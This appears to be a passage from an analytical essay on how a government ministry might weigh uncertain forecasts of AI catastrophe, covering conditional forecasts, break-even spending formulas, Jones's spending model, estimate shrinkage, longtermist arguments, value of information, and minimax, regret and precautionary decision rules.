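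Forecasters in other fields already make predictions that depend on which policy is chosen. COVID-19 teams estimated deaths with and without a given policy, and climate scientists project temperatures for different emissions paths and leave governments to decide which path to take. Popper's exception for predictions made under stated conditions covers both.

A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that nobody can do this for AI, because it is unclear what would happen without mitigation. For asteroids, we can calculate the risk assuming nobody acts. If we included the chance that someone would deflect the asteroid, the risk might be near zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it. The reader thought the baseline for the climate is reasonably clear too, since a company has no reason of its own to care about its carbon emissions.

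AI companies have a reason to control their systems, because a product that ignores instructions is a bad product. Much of the work that makes AI systems useful also makes them easier to control. If we leave out all human activity, there is no AI and no risk. No company would do what we imagine if we suppose that companies make their systems more capable while doing nothing to control them. One reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI risk.

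The reader has found a real weakness in many AI forecasts, but the ministry doesn't need to imagine a world without any safety work. Suppose the risk would be 10% if companies made no effort to control their systems, 4% with the work they do for commercial reasons, and 3% if the law also required independent testing. To judge the testing law, the ministry has to compare 4% with 3%, so it doesn't matter if the case with no effort is too unrealistic to estimate.

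Other fields also lack baselines completely free of actions that reduce the risk. During an epidemic, many people stay at home before any government tells them to, so a forecast of deaths without restrictions has to include some caution. Companies cut their emissions when they use less fuel to save money. Epidemiologists and climate scientists therefore state what they assume people will do. The forecasters in the biosecurity study did something similar for AI when they estimated the effect of blocking jailbreaks and screening DNA orders.

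A single headline figure for AI risk usually doesn't spell this out, which can seriously mislead the ministry. Suppose one expert thinks the risk is 3% whether or not governments act. Another thinks it is 20% if they don't act and 1% if they do, and is 90% sure that they will. The second expert's overall figure is

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

The two experts appear to agree, but the first thinks government action is pointless and the second thinks it removes 95% of the risk. If the ministry relaxed because of the second expert's 2.9% estimate, it would help raise the risk towards the 20% that this expert expects without government action.

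Forecasts of nuclear war, like forecasts of AI risk, can change the outcome they predict, because leaders who fear an accidental war take steps to avoid one. Nobody can say how likely nuclear war would be if no one tried to prevent it, because deterrence is itself an attempt to prevent it. If these problems made probabilities meaningless, we would have to give up estimates for nuclear war and epidemics as well. For AI, the effort to prevent harm is harder to separate from the activity that causes it, so forecasters have to describe the policies they assume in more detail.

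### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A forecaster who uses probabilities divides the future into outcomes and assigns them probabilities that add up to 100%. This assumes that the list of outcomes is complete, as it is for the roll of a die, but the most important outcome of AI may be one that nobody has imagined. Philosophers call this problem unawareness, and it differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which we know the possibilities but not which of them will happen.

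The usual way to handle an incomplete list of outcomes is to add a catch-all for everything else. This is easy for a forecast of extinction, because "AI causes human extinction by 2100" and "it doesn't" cover every possible future, so the probability is defined. Extinction by a route nobody imagined still counts as extinction.

The total risk of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate because it includes routes the forecaster hasn't thought of. Suppose she has thought of three routes, which together carry a 2% risk. The total is 4% if the routes she has missed make up half of it, and 20% if they make up nine-tenths. She can't work out from her list which total is closer to the truth.

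The forecaster could look for evidence elsewhere. Accident investigators know how often the cause of a disaster was missing from the engineers' list of dangers. The philosophical essay *Cluelessness* suggests a similar study, which would test forecasting methods both in fields where people have often found that they overlooked something important and in fields where they rarely have. The results might not carry over to AI, but they would give her a reason to prefer 4% to 20%, or the reverse, so evidence can in principle narrow the range.

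Unawareness causes more trouble when the ministry compares policies, because it then needs to know how good or bad the unlisted outcomes are as well as how likely they are. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. He argues that standard expected value calculations don't suit their decisions, because these people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter to them. He proposes a version that accounts for unawareness, and argues that its results are too imprecise to rank one strategy above another.

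*Cluelessness*, his later summary, divides the argument into three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on these impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that a better-informed version of ourselves would find its total consequences better. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we can't say what that version would think. Third, our understanding is that coarse. According to another copy of the summary, it follows that we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds.

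The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that unawareness is no more of a challenge than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases we lack information about what might happen but can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least say exactly what we are weighing. A gambler knows what each ticket pays, but someone assigning a value to "everything I haven't thought of" has no reason to choose one number over many others.

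If we have no idea whether the unknown effects are good or bad, it seems reasonable to give them an expected value of zero and decide based on the effects we know about. DiGiovanni doubts that the good and bad effects cancel exactly, because discovering one new consequence should change what we expect of those still undiscovered. A commenter on *Cluelessness* welcomed this, since we could then update in the direction of the new information. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions and that it isn't clear how to combine them.

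That reply is plausible but doesn't settle the matter, because people often reach reasonable judgements from conflicting evidence, as juries do. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for responses to DiGiovanni, and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional one, such as an original solution or a critique strong enough to move the debate.

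A further objection is that everyday decisions involve unawareness too. Nobody can list every consequence of taking a new job, yet people can have good reasons to take one. DiGiovanni replies that we can no longer compare two actions once the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details we don't know.

Suppose, for example, that the known effects of a safety rule would save 100 lives. If the effects we haven't thought of could range from 20 lives lost to 20 saved, the total is between 80 and 120 lives saved, and the rule is worth having anywhere in that range. If they could range from 1,000 lost to 1,000 saved, the total is between −900 and 1,100, and whether the rule looks good depends on which number we pick for those unknown effects.

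This is the best case for a difference in kind, because it explains how a difference in degree can become one. As unlisted effects grow, the evidence eventually stops favouring either choice. But DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to every pair of actions, not just those involving AI, provided we judge them by their consequences for everyone, forever. Preventing a nuclear war or distributing bed nets against malaria would also change the whole future in ways nobody can foresee. He accepts this, and adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

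A ministry has a narrower aim, which is to find out whether a rule will reduce the chance that AI kills a large number of people this century, at a cost it can defend. This excludes most of the consequences DiGiovanni has in mind, but some effects the ministry has not listed still matter. For example, the rule might drive AI development to a country with weaker safeguards, or make companies complacent once they have passed an official test.

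The ministry can therefore apply his threshold to each decision separately. It is hard to think of side effects that would outweigh the benefit of asking companies to report serious accidents. But trying to stop all AI research worldwide could cause wars over enforcement and the loss of medical discoveries, and the verdict could easily depend on effects that nobody has listed.

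## How much spending an uncertain risk estimate can justify

Whether an uncertain estimate of the risk can justify a measure depends partly on what the measure costs. Suppose the ministry serves 340 million people, about the population of the United States, and values each life at $10 million, as US agencies often do when they set safety rules. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone in the country, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion. A measure is worth its cost, C, if

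p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the measure's relative risk reduction and L is the loss. To break even, the measure has to remove this fraction of the risk:

r = C/(p × L)

The ministry can try this with the medians Rosenberg and colleagues reported (0.12% for sceptics and 20% for people worried about AI) and with its own two figures, which fall between them. The table shows how much of the risk a $1 billion safety programme and a $3 trillion restriction on AI development would each have to remove to justify its cost.

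| Probability of catastrophe | $1 billion programme | $3 trillion restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.025% | 74% |
| 0.38% | 0.0077% | 23% |
| 3% | 0.00098% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 0.00015% | 0.44% |

A programme that removed 0.03% of the risk would be worth $1 billion at any of these probabilities, so the ministry could fund it without deciding which forecasters to believe. A restriction that removed 10% of the risk would be well worth $3 trillion at a probability of 3% or 20%, but not at 0.12% or 0.38%.

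The calculation understates the loss by ignoring people in other countries and future generations. But it may also overstate the loss, because it assumes that everyone dies, although the catastrophe in that study could leave survivors, and it counts a death in 2090 the same as a death tomorrow. If the catastrophe is 50 years away and the ministry discounts future losses by 2% a year, L falls by a factor of 2.7. At the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, the $1 billion programme would then have to remove 0.066% of the risk to be worthwhile, which is still very little. The restriction would cost more than the whole expected loss, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if it removed all the risk.

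The $10 million figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. No country could pay $3.4 quadrillion, which is about 110 times what the US produces in a year, so the formula becomes unreliable for measures expensive enough to make people much poorer. A measure's cost should also include benefits people would lose, such as medicines that a restriction on AI would delay.

Multiplying the average risk by the average share of it that a programme removes can give a badly wrong result if the two are related. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 20% and the programme removes 0.1% of that risk. If it is easy, the risk is 0.12% and the programme removes 10% of it. On average, the programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.016 percentage points, but multiplying the two averages gives 0.51 percentage points, more than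 30 times too much.

A measure that breaks even can still cost too much, because a cheaper version might achieve nearly as much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's result on information security spending. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects without protection. If those assumptions held for AI, a ministry that accepted the sceptics' figure should spend at most $1.5 trillion, even if a $3 trillion restriction would remove 80% of the risk. The assumptions may not hold for AI, because some restrictions might not reduce the risk at all until they are nearly complete.

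### How well anyone can predict a measure's effect

The ministry has many estimates of p but few of r, which is also a forecast. In the biosecurity study, experts estimated the effect of two specified safeguards over one year. For AI catastrophe, people mostly assume a value for r and work out what would follow. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, suppose that £1 billion of grants would lower the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome by 0.001 percentage points. They call their figures conservative but give no evidence for this one.

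*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* compares several guesses about how much $1 million could reduce the risk of extinction from any cause. Its own figure, which is deliberately cautious, is 2 in 100 trillion. This assumes that all human labour over the next thousand years could change the chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million contributes in proportion to the share of that labour it would buy. Todd estimates that $100 billion could cut the risk by one percentage point, which implies at least 1 in 10 million for each $1 million if the first dollars do the most good. The paper warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously.

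If we scale these guesses up to $1 billion and use the same value of life, the programme is worth either $68,000 or $340 billion. The guesses differ by a factor of five million, while the sceptics' and the worried group's estimates of p differ by a factor of about 170. The comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because the two guesses cover different periods and one is meant to be low. Even so, a ministry that spent its whole research budget on refining p would neglect the effect of spending on the risk, which is more uncertain.

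A measure can also increase the risk, in which case r is negative and the measure is not worth funding at any price. Greaves and colleagues named OpenAI's work as an example of efforts to give AI systems the right values. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Someone who thinks those products made companies race to build more powerful systems could conclude that funding OpenAI had raised the risk.

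Restrictions can also backfire, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) mentions a more general argument that faster technological progress can bring safety sooner. If people are already in danger, slowing progress may only prolong the danger.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes the risk of keeping an AI system in use, which accumulates every month, from the risk of moving to a more capable one. Slowing down adds months of the first risk without changing the second, so it helps only if researchers use the time to make AI safer. If existing systems carried a 0.2% risk each month, a year's delay would add about 2.4 percentage points. Safety research during that year would have to lower the risk of moving to the more capable system by more than that to reduce the overall risk. Gan notes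 that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

Gan's main scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. To keep the risk below a monthly limit, a company has to make its most advanced system about 57 times safer than it would be without safety research. At the productivity the scenario assumes, this takes at least 17 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to the research. The company has 30 months to finish developing the system. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the company can't meet both the limit and the deadline.

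The effect of a measure can also depend on the size of the risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models moving some computing power from customers to safety research. In the model, this lowers a 75% risk to 51%, a relative reduction of 32%, and a 25% risk to 14%, a relative reduction of 44%. These numbers come from a model, so they illustrate the relationship but aren't evidence of what a real company would achieve.

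### Jones's estimate of the right amount

The break-even formula tests one measure at a time. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, instead asks what share of its income a country should spend on the problem. In the model, people spend a share s of GDP each year for T years, after which AI either kills everyone or never will. The risk that remains is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

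δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the largest fraction of it that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable part that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ to 1%, φ and ξ to one half, and T to ten years. It values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

Under these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows how this figure changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

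| Assumption | Share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Catastrophe comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
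| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations (1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year). It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

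However, the baseline recommendation fails the break-even test. Jones puts GDP at about $85,000 a person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth $100,000, by Jones's own figure.

The likely cause is that the model seems to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, which makes spending look ten times cheaper than it is. If we measure both in years and keep everything else the same, the recommended spending in the baseline case falls to zero. Of the twelve cases in Jones's table of results, only the one that counts a future generation still justifies any spending, about 5% of GDP a year.

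With this correction, the model's optimal spending depends heavily on the risk. If the other assumptions stay at their baseline values, no spending is worthwhile unless the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%. Optimal spending is about 2.7% of GDP a year if the risk is 3%, and about 23% of GDP a year if the risk is 20%. The averages from Jones's simulations would presumably fall too, since the simulations use the same equation.

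This doesn't undermine Jones's simpler argument that people should pay a lot to avoid even a small chance of death. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US gave up about 4% of GDP, or $3,400 a person, to fight a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk entirely was worth $30,000 a person, so the response was worthwhile if it removed more than about 11% of the risk. Jones also suggests that a 1% risk from AI over two decades could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. Over 20 years, that adds up to one year's GDP, or $85,000 a person. Removing the whole risk would be worth $100,000 a person, so the spending would have to remove at least 85% of it to be worthwhile.

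The corrected result also depends on ξ, which Jones assumes rather than estimates. In the baseline, $1 billion removes only about 0.0011% of the risk. That isn't enough to break even at a risk of 1%, let alone at the sceptics' 0.12%. A $1 billion programme that removed 0.03% of the risk would be about 27 times as effective as the model assumes. Such programmes may well exist, especially if governments have so far spent little on the problem, but the ministry would need evidence that a particular programme is that effective, not just that its price is low.

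### Why noisy estimates should count for less

Suppose an analyst estimates that a $10 billion programme would remove 1% of the risk. At the sceptics' probability, it needs to remove only about 0.25% to justify its cost, so it seems well worth funding. But suppose the ministry also knows that programmes of this kind remove 0.1% of the risk on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so some increase the risk. If the analyst's estimate is very noisy, the ministry should rely mostly on what it already believed about such programmes.

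If both the prior belief and the error in the estimate follow normal distributions, the weight on the estimate is

prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

With a standard error of 0.9 points, the 1% estimate gets a weight of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.81), or 10%. The ministry should expect the programme to remove 0.1% + 10% × (1% − 0.1%) = 0.19% of the risk, which is too little to justify the cost. If the same 1% estimate had a standard error of only 0.3 points, its weight would be 50% and the expected reduction would be 0.55%, which is enough to justify the cost.

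Forecasts usually become noisier as their time horizon lengthens. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, David Bernard uses a model by Duncan Webb in which this growing noise means that longer-range estimates get less weight. To find out how quickly this happens, he took eight trials of programmes such as cash transfers, deworming and psychotherapy in poor countries, some lasting up to 20 years. He statistically predicted the long-term effects from the short-term ones and compared the predictions with what happened.

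The noise variance grew by about 0.0009 a year, against a prior variance of 0.054. With those figures, a forecast should get 75% of the weight at 20 years and 44% at 75 years. Bernard calculates that the weight falls to 10% after 561 years. But the data are also consistent with no growth in noise, or with growth more than three times as fast. The weight could reach 10% after 68 years if the growth speeds up over time, or after 13,276 years if it slows down.

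Bernard calls it a "heroic assumption" that a trend over 20 years will continue indefinitely. The trials also involved familiar programmes with measured early results. Nobody has such results for how much an AI safety programme reduces the chance of extinction, so a ministry should expect much more noise in that estimate than in one from a deworming trial. The formula is still useful, because to apply it the ministry has to state how reliable it thinks an estimate is.

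The choice of prior also needs to be justified. If the ministry is less sure of its prior at longer horizons, the prior variance grows, and the weight on the estimate may not fall as the horizon lengthens. A normal distribution also poorly describes the beliefs of someone who thinks AI will turn out either very well or very badly. Shrinking a subjective probability toward the prior could count the forecaster's doubts twice, as could correcting it for model error.

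Shrinkage is especially important when the ministry chooses among many programmes. If ten programmes would each remove exactly 0.1% of the risk, and the estimates of their effects have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the highest estimate will average about 0.25%. If each programme costs $10 billion, the one that looks best could appear to break even at the sceptics' probability, although none is worth the money.

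The option with the highest estimate is, on average, worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first if error has inflated its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in 2006. The effect grows with the number of options and the amount of noise. If some programmes have much noisier estimates than others, the ministry will tend to choose those with the weakest evidence. It can correct for this by shrinking every estimate towards its prior before comparing them, provided the prior is reasonable.

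### The far future and Pascal's wager

The ministry's calculation counts only people alive today. Greaves and colleagues argue that the future matters far more, because it could contain so many people. They assume a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people in each century, which gives an expected future population of at least 100 trillion. If £1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, a £10,000 donation lowers it by one in ten billion. Multiplying that reduction by 100 trillion people gives the equivalent of 10,000 lives saved. They estimate that the best charities working on short-term human problems save about four lives with the same money.

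This assumes that a catastrophe avoided now won't happen later. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, tests that assumption by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would produce the equivalent of 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on preventing extinction might do far more good, but later events could cancel its effect. Another catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or another intelligent species might have evolved if humanity had died out.

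*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* compares the expected value of preventing extinction with that of spending on public health. In the version where people eventually settle other star systems, preventing extinction has the higher expected value only if such events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving this century, which implies an annual risk about 50 times that limit. If the risk stayed at that level for ever, public health would have the higher expected value. The case for preventing extinction becomes much stronger when the paper allows for uncertainty about the rate, but on some plausible views of the world, that case depends heavily on tiny probabilities of an enormous future.

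Thorstad, who challenged the power-seeking theorems, has made the related criticism that saving humanity this century gains much less than it seems to if the risk of extinction is high in every century. With a constant 20% risk per century, humanity would last five centuries on average if it were certain to survive this one, which means 50 billion lives rather than 100 trillion. The £10,000 donation would then save five expected lives instead of 10,000, hardly more than the ordinary charity would. So people who think the danger is greatest can't assume that preventing it has the greatest long-term value.

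A common reply is that this is an unusually dangerous period, and that the risk will fall once people learn to control technologies such as AI. Thorstad points out that the risk would have to fall very far and stay low. An expected 100 trillion people would require a risk of about 0.01% a century. Defenders can answer that they don't need to be confident of this, because even a 1% chance of it would alone make the donation worth 100 lives. But then almost all of the donation's value comes from that 1%, and nobody has good evidence to rule out a chance of 0.01%, which would make it worth one life.

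Some critics compare arguments like this to Pascal's wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice, however small the chance of receiving it. This reasoning seems to justify spending on anything, as long as somebody describes a large enough reward.

The comparison doesn't apply to a 1% risk of catastrophe. People insure their houses against fires less likely than that, and a government that ignored a 1% chance of losing its whole population would be reckless. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is still about one in 800.

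The chance that a single donation matters is far smaller, at one in ten billion in the example above. Any small contribution to a large project is unlikely to decide the outcome by itself. One voter rarely decides an election, but organising a campaign can still be worthwhile. The £10,000 donation is 1/100,000 of a £1 billion programme, so the critic should judge the whole programme, which lowers the risk by one in 100,000. That is still a small chance of success, and in this example it depends on an assumed number.

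Extinction also differs from most of the small risks that governments reduce because it would kill everyone at once. If a road safety rule lowers each of 340 million people's independent risk of death by one in a million, it will save about 340 lives, and the actual number is unlikely to be far from that. If an AI programme lowers the chance that everyone dies by one in a million, the expected number of lives saved is also 340, but it will almost certainly save nobody. A ministry that compares only expected lives saved would rank the two equally. One that also cares how likely it is to save anyone would prefer the road rule, though it should then explain why being surer of saving some lives justifies passing up a programme with the same expected benefit.

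A ministry can spend money on AI safety without first resolving these arguments. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They also think democratic governments can't rely on arguments about the value of the far future, because those arguments would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. The ministry's break-even figures don't count future people or rely on tiny values of p, but they can still depend on a very small r.

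### When to pay for more information

If the ministry doesn't know whether a measure is worthwhile, it can be worth finding out more first. Information is useful only if it could change the decision. Learning whether the risk is 0.12% or 20% wouldn't help the ministry decide whether to fund the $1 billion programme that removes 0.03% of it, because the programme is worth funding in both cases. Checking whether the programme really removes 0.03% would be more useful.

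The size of the risk matters more when a measure is expensive. A $3 trillion restriction that would remove 20% of the risk is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.44%. Suppose the ministry gives a 99% chance that the right figure is 0.12% and a 1% chance that it is 20%. Its average estimate is 0.32%, so it won't impose the restriction. If the right figure is 20%, that decision forgoes a net benefit of $133 trillion. A study that revealed the right figure would therefore be worth up to 1% of this, or $1.33 trillion.

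No study could do that, but a much weaker one could still be valuable. For example, a test of AI systems might have a 60% chance of an alarming result if the right figure is 20%, and a 30% chance if it is 0.12%. An alarming result would raise the ministry's average to 0.51%, enough to justify the restriction. Given the chance of that result, the test would be worth about $150 billion. If an alarming result were only one and a half times as likely under the higher figure as under the lower one, it wouldn't change the decision, and the test would be worth nothing for this purpose.

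Now suppose the ministry gives the two figures equal chances. The average is about 10%, so the restriction already looks worthwhile. Waiting for a perfect study would avoid a net loss of $2.2 trillion if the sceptics were right, so at even odds the study is worth at most $1.1 trillion. But if the worried group is right, the restriction prevents an expected loss of $136 trillion. If waiting forfeits even 2% of that benefit, the delay costs more on average than the study could save. The ministry should therefore impose the restriction and continue the research, so that it can lift the restriction if the results are reassuring. Waiting makes more sense if the ministry could never recover most of the $3 trillion.

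Greaves and colleagues suggest that donors who can't yet find a good long-term project could fund research or save their money for a better opportunity. That is reasonable if such an opportunity is likely to come and they will recognise it. Saving until 2050 would be a mistake, though, if the most important decisions about AI come before then.

Research into what a measure does can be worth more than another survey about the risk. In Gan's model of how to divide computing power, a regulator that commits to a fixed rule before it knows how safety research works usually loses little. It can lose much more if safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Before spending heavily on safety research, the ministry should therefore try to find out how often it has this effect. The ministry can't wait indefinitely, because people would meanwhile be using AI systems without the protection that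 safety research might have provided.

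## Choosing policies without a trusted probability

Even the case for waiting relied on a probability, because the value of a study depended on how likely the sceptics were to be right. A ministry that doesn't trust any such estimate still has to choose, since doing nothing is also a policy. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without a trusted probability, and a small table of costs is enough to compare them.

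Suppose the risk of catastrophe is either low (0.12%, the sceptics' estimate) or high (20%, the worried group's estimate). The ministry can do nothing, prepare flexibly (by hiring experts, testing AI systems and drafting emergency rules) or strictly restrict AI development. Losses are measured on a scale where 100 is the average loss if the ministry does nothing and the risk is high.

| Policy | Cost if the risk is low | Cost if the risk is high |
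|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Flexible preparation | 2 | 60 |
| Strict restriction | 20 | 10 |

These costs are invented, and the sceptics' 0.12% is small enough to treat as zero. Restriction costs 20 if the risk is low because people miss out on AI systems that would have been safe. It costs 10 if the risk is high, mostly because of danger that restriction fails to remove, since the missed systems would have brought little benefit. A real restriction could be very expensive. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, modelled an economy that gave up autonomous AI agents until 2045. To be worthwhile, that choice would need other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP.

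If q is the chance that the risk is high, the expected costs are 100q for doing nothing, 2 + 58q for preparation and 20 − 10q for restriction. Preparation beats doing nothing when q is above 4.8% (2/42), and restriction beats preparation when q is above 26.5% (18/68).

The ministry's 3% and 0.38% are chances of catastrophe, so we have to convert them to values of q before comparing them with these thresholds. 3% corresponds to a q of about 14.5%, because 0.145 × 20% + 0.855 × 0.12% = 3%. By the same arithmetic, 0.38% corresponds to a q of about 1.3%. The AI experts' 3% therefore favours preparation, and the superforecasters' 0.38% favours doing nothing.

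### Minimax and regret

The minimax rule is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of q. The worst outcomes here are 100, 60 and 20, so the rule favors restriction. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote the statistician Abraham Wald, who thought in 1950 that a minimax solution was generally reasonable when prior probabilities are unknown or don't exist.

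Leonard Savage suggested a different rule from Wald's, based on regret. A policy's regret is how much more it costs than the best policy would have cost in the same circumstances. Savage's rule, called minimax regret, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Regret if the risk is low | Regret if the risk is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 90 | 90 |
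| Flexible preparation | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Strict restriction | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The ministry would also choose restriction under this rule. Climate researchers use the rule too. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares emissions policies across 100 possible states of the world, picks the one with the smallest maximum regret, and concludes that allowing for errors in the models favours faster cuts. The paper also considers picking the policy with the lowest average regret. In the ministry's table, using a simple average would be the same as minimising expected cost with q set at 50%, so the choice would depend on a probability that nobody has argued for.

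Restriction is best under both rules only because its worst outcome is mild. But enforcing it could start a war, even if AI would have been harmless. If we raise the loss from restriction at low risk from 20 to 70 to reflect this, the worst outcomes become 100, 60 and 70, and the largest regrets become 90, 50 and 70, so preparation is best under both rules. If we raise the loss only to 55, restriction is still best under minimax (55 against 60), but preparation is best under minimax regret (50 against 55).

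Adding a bad option can also change which policy minimax regret selects. Suppose the cost stays at 55 and the options now include a total ban on AI, which would cost 200 if the risk is low and nothing if it is high. No sensible rule would pick the ban, but it is now the best policy at high risk, so the regret of preparation rises from 50 to 60. The largest regret of restriction stays at 55, so the rule switches to restriction. An official who wanted restriction could therefore get the rule to select it by adding a proposal that nobody would accept.

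Minimax doesn't have that fault, but a ministry using it would choose restriction in the original table even if the chance of high risk were one in a million. It would abandon restriction if the table also included an equally remote chance that restriction causes a war costing 1,000. The ministry still has to judge how likely outcomes are in order to decide which ones to put in the table.

### The precautionary principle

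The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that a government shouldn't wait for proof of a serious danger before acting against it. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel says a usable version has to specify how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take when both conditions hold. For example, the ministry could rule out any policy if there is credible evidence that it could cost 60 or more. In the original table, that leaves only restriction.

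The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids everything, because both taking precautions and doing nothing carry dangers. His objection holds for the table in which restriction could cost 70. Every policy there could cost 60 or more, so the ministry's rule would forbid all three.

Steel answers that the principle must be applied consistently, so nobody can use a version of it to justify a precaution that the same version forbids. The ministry can't restrict AI on the grounds that costs of 60 are intolerable if restriction might cost 70. It has to adopt a different version. If it raises the limit to 65, only preparation passes. If it always used the lowest limit that at least one policy could pass, it would be following minimax. So Sunstein's objection defeats a rule against all serious dangers, but not a rule that compares the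 dangers of each option.

The ministry could instead demand better evidence. If it decided that the evidence was credible for an AI catastrophe but not for a war over enforcement, it could leave the war out, and restriction would be acceptable again. But it would have to apply the same standard to each danger. The cases for both rest largely on arguments about how future systems and people would behave, so a ministry that accepts such arguments for one can't dismiss the other merely because it has never happened.

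Sunstein thinks there is a case for precaution to eliminate the worst outcome when it would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, as long as governments also consider what that would cost. In the original table, avoiding a loss of 100 costs at most 20, which is a good bargain. If restriction cost 55 at low risk, it would be much harder to defend.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

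The ministry usually knows more than minimax uses. It may be unable to defend a single value of q but still be confident that q isn't 90%. An imprecise probability can represent this knowledge as a range of values for q, but the ministry still needs a rule for choosing a policy based on that range.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that no single probability can explain. In the version that Gilboa and Schmeidler use, urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. Many don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on a ball from urn A.

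If somebody prefers to bet on black from urn A rather than urn B, they must think black from urn B is less than 50% likely. If they also prefer to bet on red from urn A, they must think the same of red from urn B. But the ball has to be red or black, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Ellsberg observed that people who choose this way do so deliberately and in an orderly way. They act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they don't expect the worst.

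Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this into a rule. The decision maker considers every probability in the range, finds each option's lowest expected value, and picks the option with the highest one. If urn B could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on either colour from it has a lowest expected value of $30, compared with $50 for urn A.

Under this rule, the ministry picks the policy with the lowest worst-case expected cost. Suppose the ministry's range for q runs from 1.3% to 14.5%, the values that match its two forecasts.

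| Policy | Lowest expected cost | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| Flexible preparation | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| Strict restriction | 18.6 | 19.9 |

Under this rule the ministry would choose preparation, whereas under minimax it would choose restriction. If the range were 0 to 100%, the two rules would be the same. With the lower end at 1.3%, the choice switches to restriction once the upper end passes about 31%, so the ministry would have to defend the upper end carefully.

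*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two kinds of preference that this rule combines. A choice is "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the range, and "subjectively rational" if its worst expected value across the range is at least as high. Preparation beats restriction at every probability from 1.3% to 14.5%, so anyone who accepts that range should agree with the ranking. But doing nothing beats preparation when the probability is below 4.8%. Choosing between preparation and doing nothing therefore depends on the ministry's caution as well as its evidence, and the ministry should admit this to people who would rather save the money.

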